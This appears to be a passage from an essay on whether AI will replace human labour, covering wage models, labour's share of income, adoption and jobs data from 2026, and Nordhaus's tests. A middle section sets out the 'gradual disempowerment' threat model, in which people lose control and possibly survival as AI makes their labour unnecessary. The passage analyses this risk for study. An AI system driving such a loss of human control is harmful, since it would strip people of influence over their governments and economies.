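Today's chip prices can't be used in this formula to predict wages, because in Restrepo's model companies compete for chips that can do valuable work, which raises their price. If a chip that rents for 3 dollars an hour (an illustrative price) could do the job of an engineer who earns 60, its price would rise, so the engineer's wage would not fall to 3 dollars. Making more chips would not bring the price back down, because in the model there is always more useful work for them to do.

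In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. To prove this, he imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing what such a group produced before AI. He assumes a competitive economy, which already gets the most output it can from its resources, so the move can't increase total output. The group must therefore already earn at least as much as it would produce in the zone. Individual workers can still lose a great deal, because the result covers only total wages.

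Labour's *share* of income still goes to zero. If the economy grew a hundredfold while total wages doubled, a labour share of 60 per cent would fall to 1.2 per cent. Restrepo shows that, once machines can do all the bottleneck work, labour's share can't exceed the human share of all computation, counting each person as the compute needed to replace them. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second for each person, 8 billion people have 500 times the computing power of the AI chips in use at the end of 2025. If the chips' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match humanity's in late 2032, and ten years later the human share would be about 0.01 per cent. Replacing a person may take much more compute than this, and chip sales may slow first.

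Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain so reliably. If growth also needs scarce materials that neither people nor machines can easily make, extra compute adds less and less. Restrepo accepts that his proof about wages no longer holds in that case. He replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though this may not help people who own none of those resources.

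They also point out that the proof compares an economy without AI to one with AI everywhere, whereas workers are moving from partial automation to full automation. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

The transition could be gradual or abrupt. If compute is scarce, machines take over each kind of work only when there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If missing algorithms are the obstacle, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a profession's wages. The chip shortage of 2026 suggests a gradual transition for work that AI can already do. Scarce chips offer workers less protection where AI still needs a new algorithm, because once it is found, employers could move chips from less valuable uses.

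### Losing control without a takeover

Restrepo assumes that markets pay people what their work is worth and that society can share out the income from compute. The next argument is that people might not be able to insist on a share of that income if nobody needed their labour.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. People influence economies and governments explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. But economies and governments also serve people because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If AI did the work, and its owners paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself.

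Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. A company that insisted on slower human managers would lose customers to one that didn't, and a state that kept AI out of its army would fear a rival that used it. Changes in one system would also weaken the others. Companies that profited from AI could lobby for looser rules, while people who spent their days with AI-made culture might see less reason to object.

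Oil states provide a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes them, and many oil-funded governments are autocratic. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If AI followed the same pattern, whether a government still listened to its citizens would depend largely on how strong its institutions were before human labour lost its value.

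Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute kind, they become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). This could also lead to extinction, since people in an economy that didn't need them could be outbid for the land and energy that produce their food.

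The early stages of replacement might not involve autonomous machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will start to drift away from what people want even though people still appear to be doing it.

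In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out society's reactions, and that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people would organise, strike and vote against AI, and that countries would respond differently. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrived.

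People are already resisting, through local moratoria on data centres and the bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, and this is a strong objection to the idea that human decline would be smooth and unopposed. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so strikes lose their force as machines replace labour. Workers would have to strike early, before the harm was obvious.

Permanent loss of control also requires more than dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions: people lose meaningful influence, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. People depend completely on electricity grids, for example, but can still change who runs them. Supporting premise 6 requires a reason to think that dependence on AI would be harder to reverse. The best candidate reason is that people might no longer understand the systems well enough to run them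 without AI, or be able to afford to try.

### What could slow replacement

The most familiar reason replacement might be slow is that the tasks machines can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. If a hospital can diagnose patients instantly but still has too few nurses, it can't treat many more people, so nurses become more valuable. Restrepo's model works roughly this way until machines can do a profession's last task. Genewein and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks attract investment, because whoever automates one earns the most. Bottlenecks therefore protect workers for as long as the remaining tasks are technically hard to automate, which may be anywhere from a few months to decades, depending on the job.

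Physical work may take longer to automate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters study how capable AI might become but rarely how difficult particular technologies are to build. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Machines that think faster would shorten such delays by an unknown amount. Epoch AI could think of only one public calculation of the kind it calls for. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double within weeks. But the calculation assumes the robots already exist, and most physical work still lacks them.

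Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", and slow adoption is central to their view. They compare AI to electricity and reject the tendency to treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, such as a code editor built on it, and from diffusion, in which people adopt the product and change how they work. Growth in compute mostly speeds up invention.

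Where mistakes are dangerous, AI can take decades to come into wide use. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool meant to detect sepsis in hospital patients. It did well in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In a paper summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has improved less.

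Some faults appear only once a system is in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which started honking at each other when crowded into a car park at night. If every improvement needs a real-world trial, AI can't improve faster than its users can try it out.

Critics of the "normal technology" view accept that AI's effects may be gradual at first. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* replies that this doesn't make AI normal, because a gradual start is little evidence of how far the change will go. Electricity is also an imperfect guide to the pace of change, because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, while an office worker can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. This argument works well for office software but much less well for hospitals, where the delay comes from testing rather than installation.

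Institutions may also reserve decisions for humans. Laws can require a doctor to sign a prescription or a judge to pass sentence, however good the machines are. This could preserve some jobs indefinitely, since lawmakers can keep such a rule even when it costs money. Such rules protect human control less well, because a judge who approves a thousand machine-written rulings a day has formal authority over them but very little influence.

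### Jobs and adoption in 2026

The evidence so far shows machines taking over tasks and perhaps some entry-level jobs. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half. Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

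Young workers show the clearest sign of displacement. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. One would expect this if AI did the simpler work that employers used to give beginners. But the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". The 19 per cent is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean AI destroyed a fifth of these jobs. Some of the missing workers may have found other work.

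Graduate unemployment is weaker evidence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put it at 5.8 per cent for recent American graduates in early 2025, when the rate for all workers was about 4 per cent. At that time the best AI agents could do only about an hour's programming work, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the difference. A later rise would be stronger evidence if it were concentrated among graduates in fields exposed to AI.

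Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that software engineering is the best test case, because AI is most capable there and programmers adopted it unusually fast. According to MIT Sloan's summary in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If releases kept responding to code in this way, programmers would have to write about 15 times as much code to release twice as much software.

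Bottlenecks may explain the gap. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. AI agents also finish fewer than half of even the two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. These limits explain why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, but they are a weaker reason to think it won't, because developers are also trying to automate the checking and the decisions.

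### Nordhaus's tests

If machines were replacing human labour throughout the economy, national statistics should eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus devised a set of tests for whether growth in computing could make the whole economy grow ever faster. That depends mainly on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, including labour. If it substitutes easily, productivity growth should accelerate, capital's share of income should rise towards 100 per cent, and computers and software should make up a growing part of all capital.

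Nordhaus found that the two shares were rising but that productivity growth wasn't accelerating. Extending the trends, he estimated that the shares would take about a century to reach the levels a singularity requires, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data end before AI could do much office work, so the tests need repeating. One would probably give a stronger result now. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of that is for data centres. But this spending shows that companies expect AI to replace or assist a great deal of labour. The share of firms reporting higher profits has stayed flat, which suggests that most are still waiting for it to do so.

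The tests can also miss the start of an acceleration, because it looks much like ordinary exponential growth and official statistics arrive late. Passing them would be good evidence that replacement in the third sense had begun. That they fail today is good evidence that it hasn't begun yet, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Even a pass wouldn't show whether machines had replaced humans in the fourth sense, because a country's accounts record who earns its income, not who makes its decisions.
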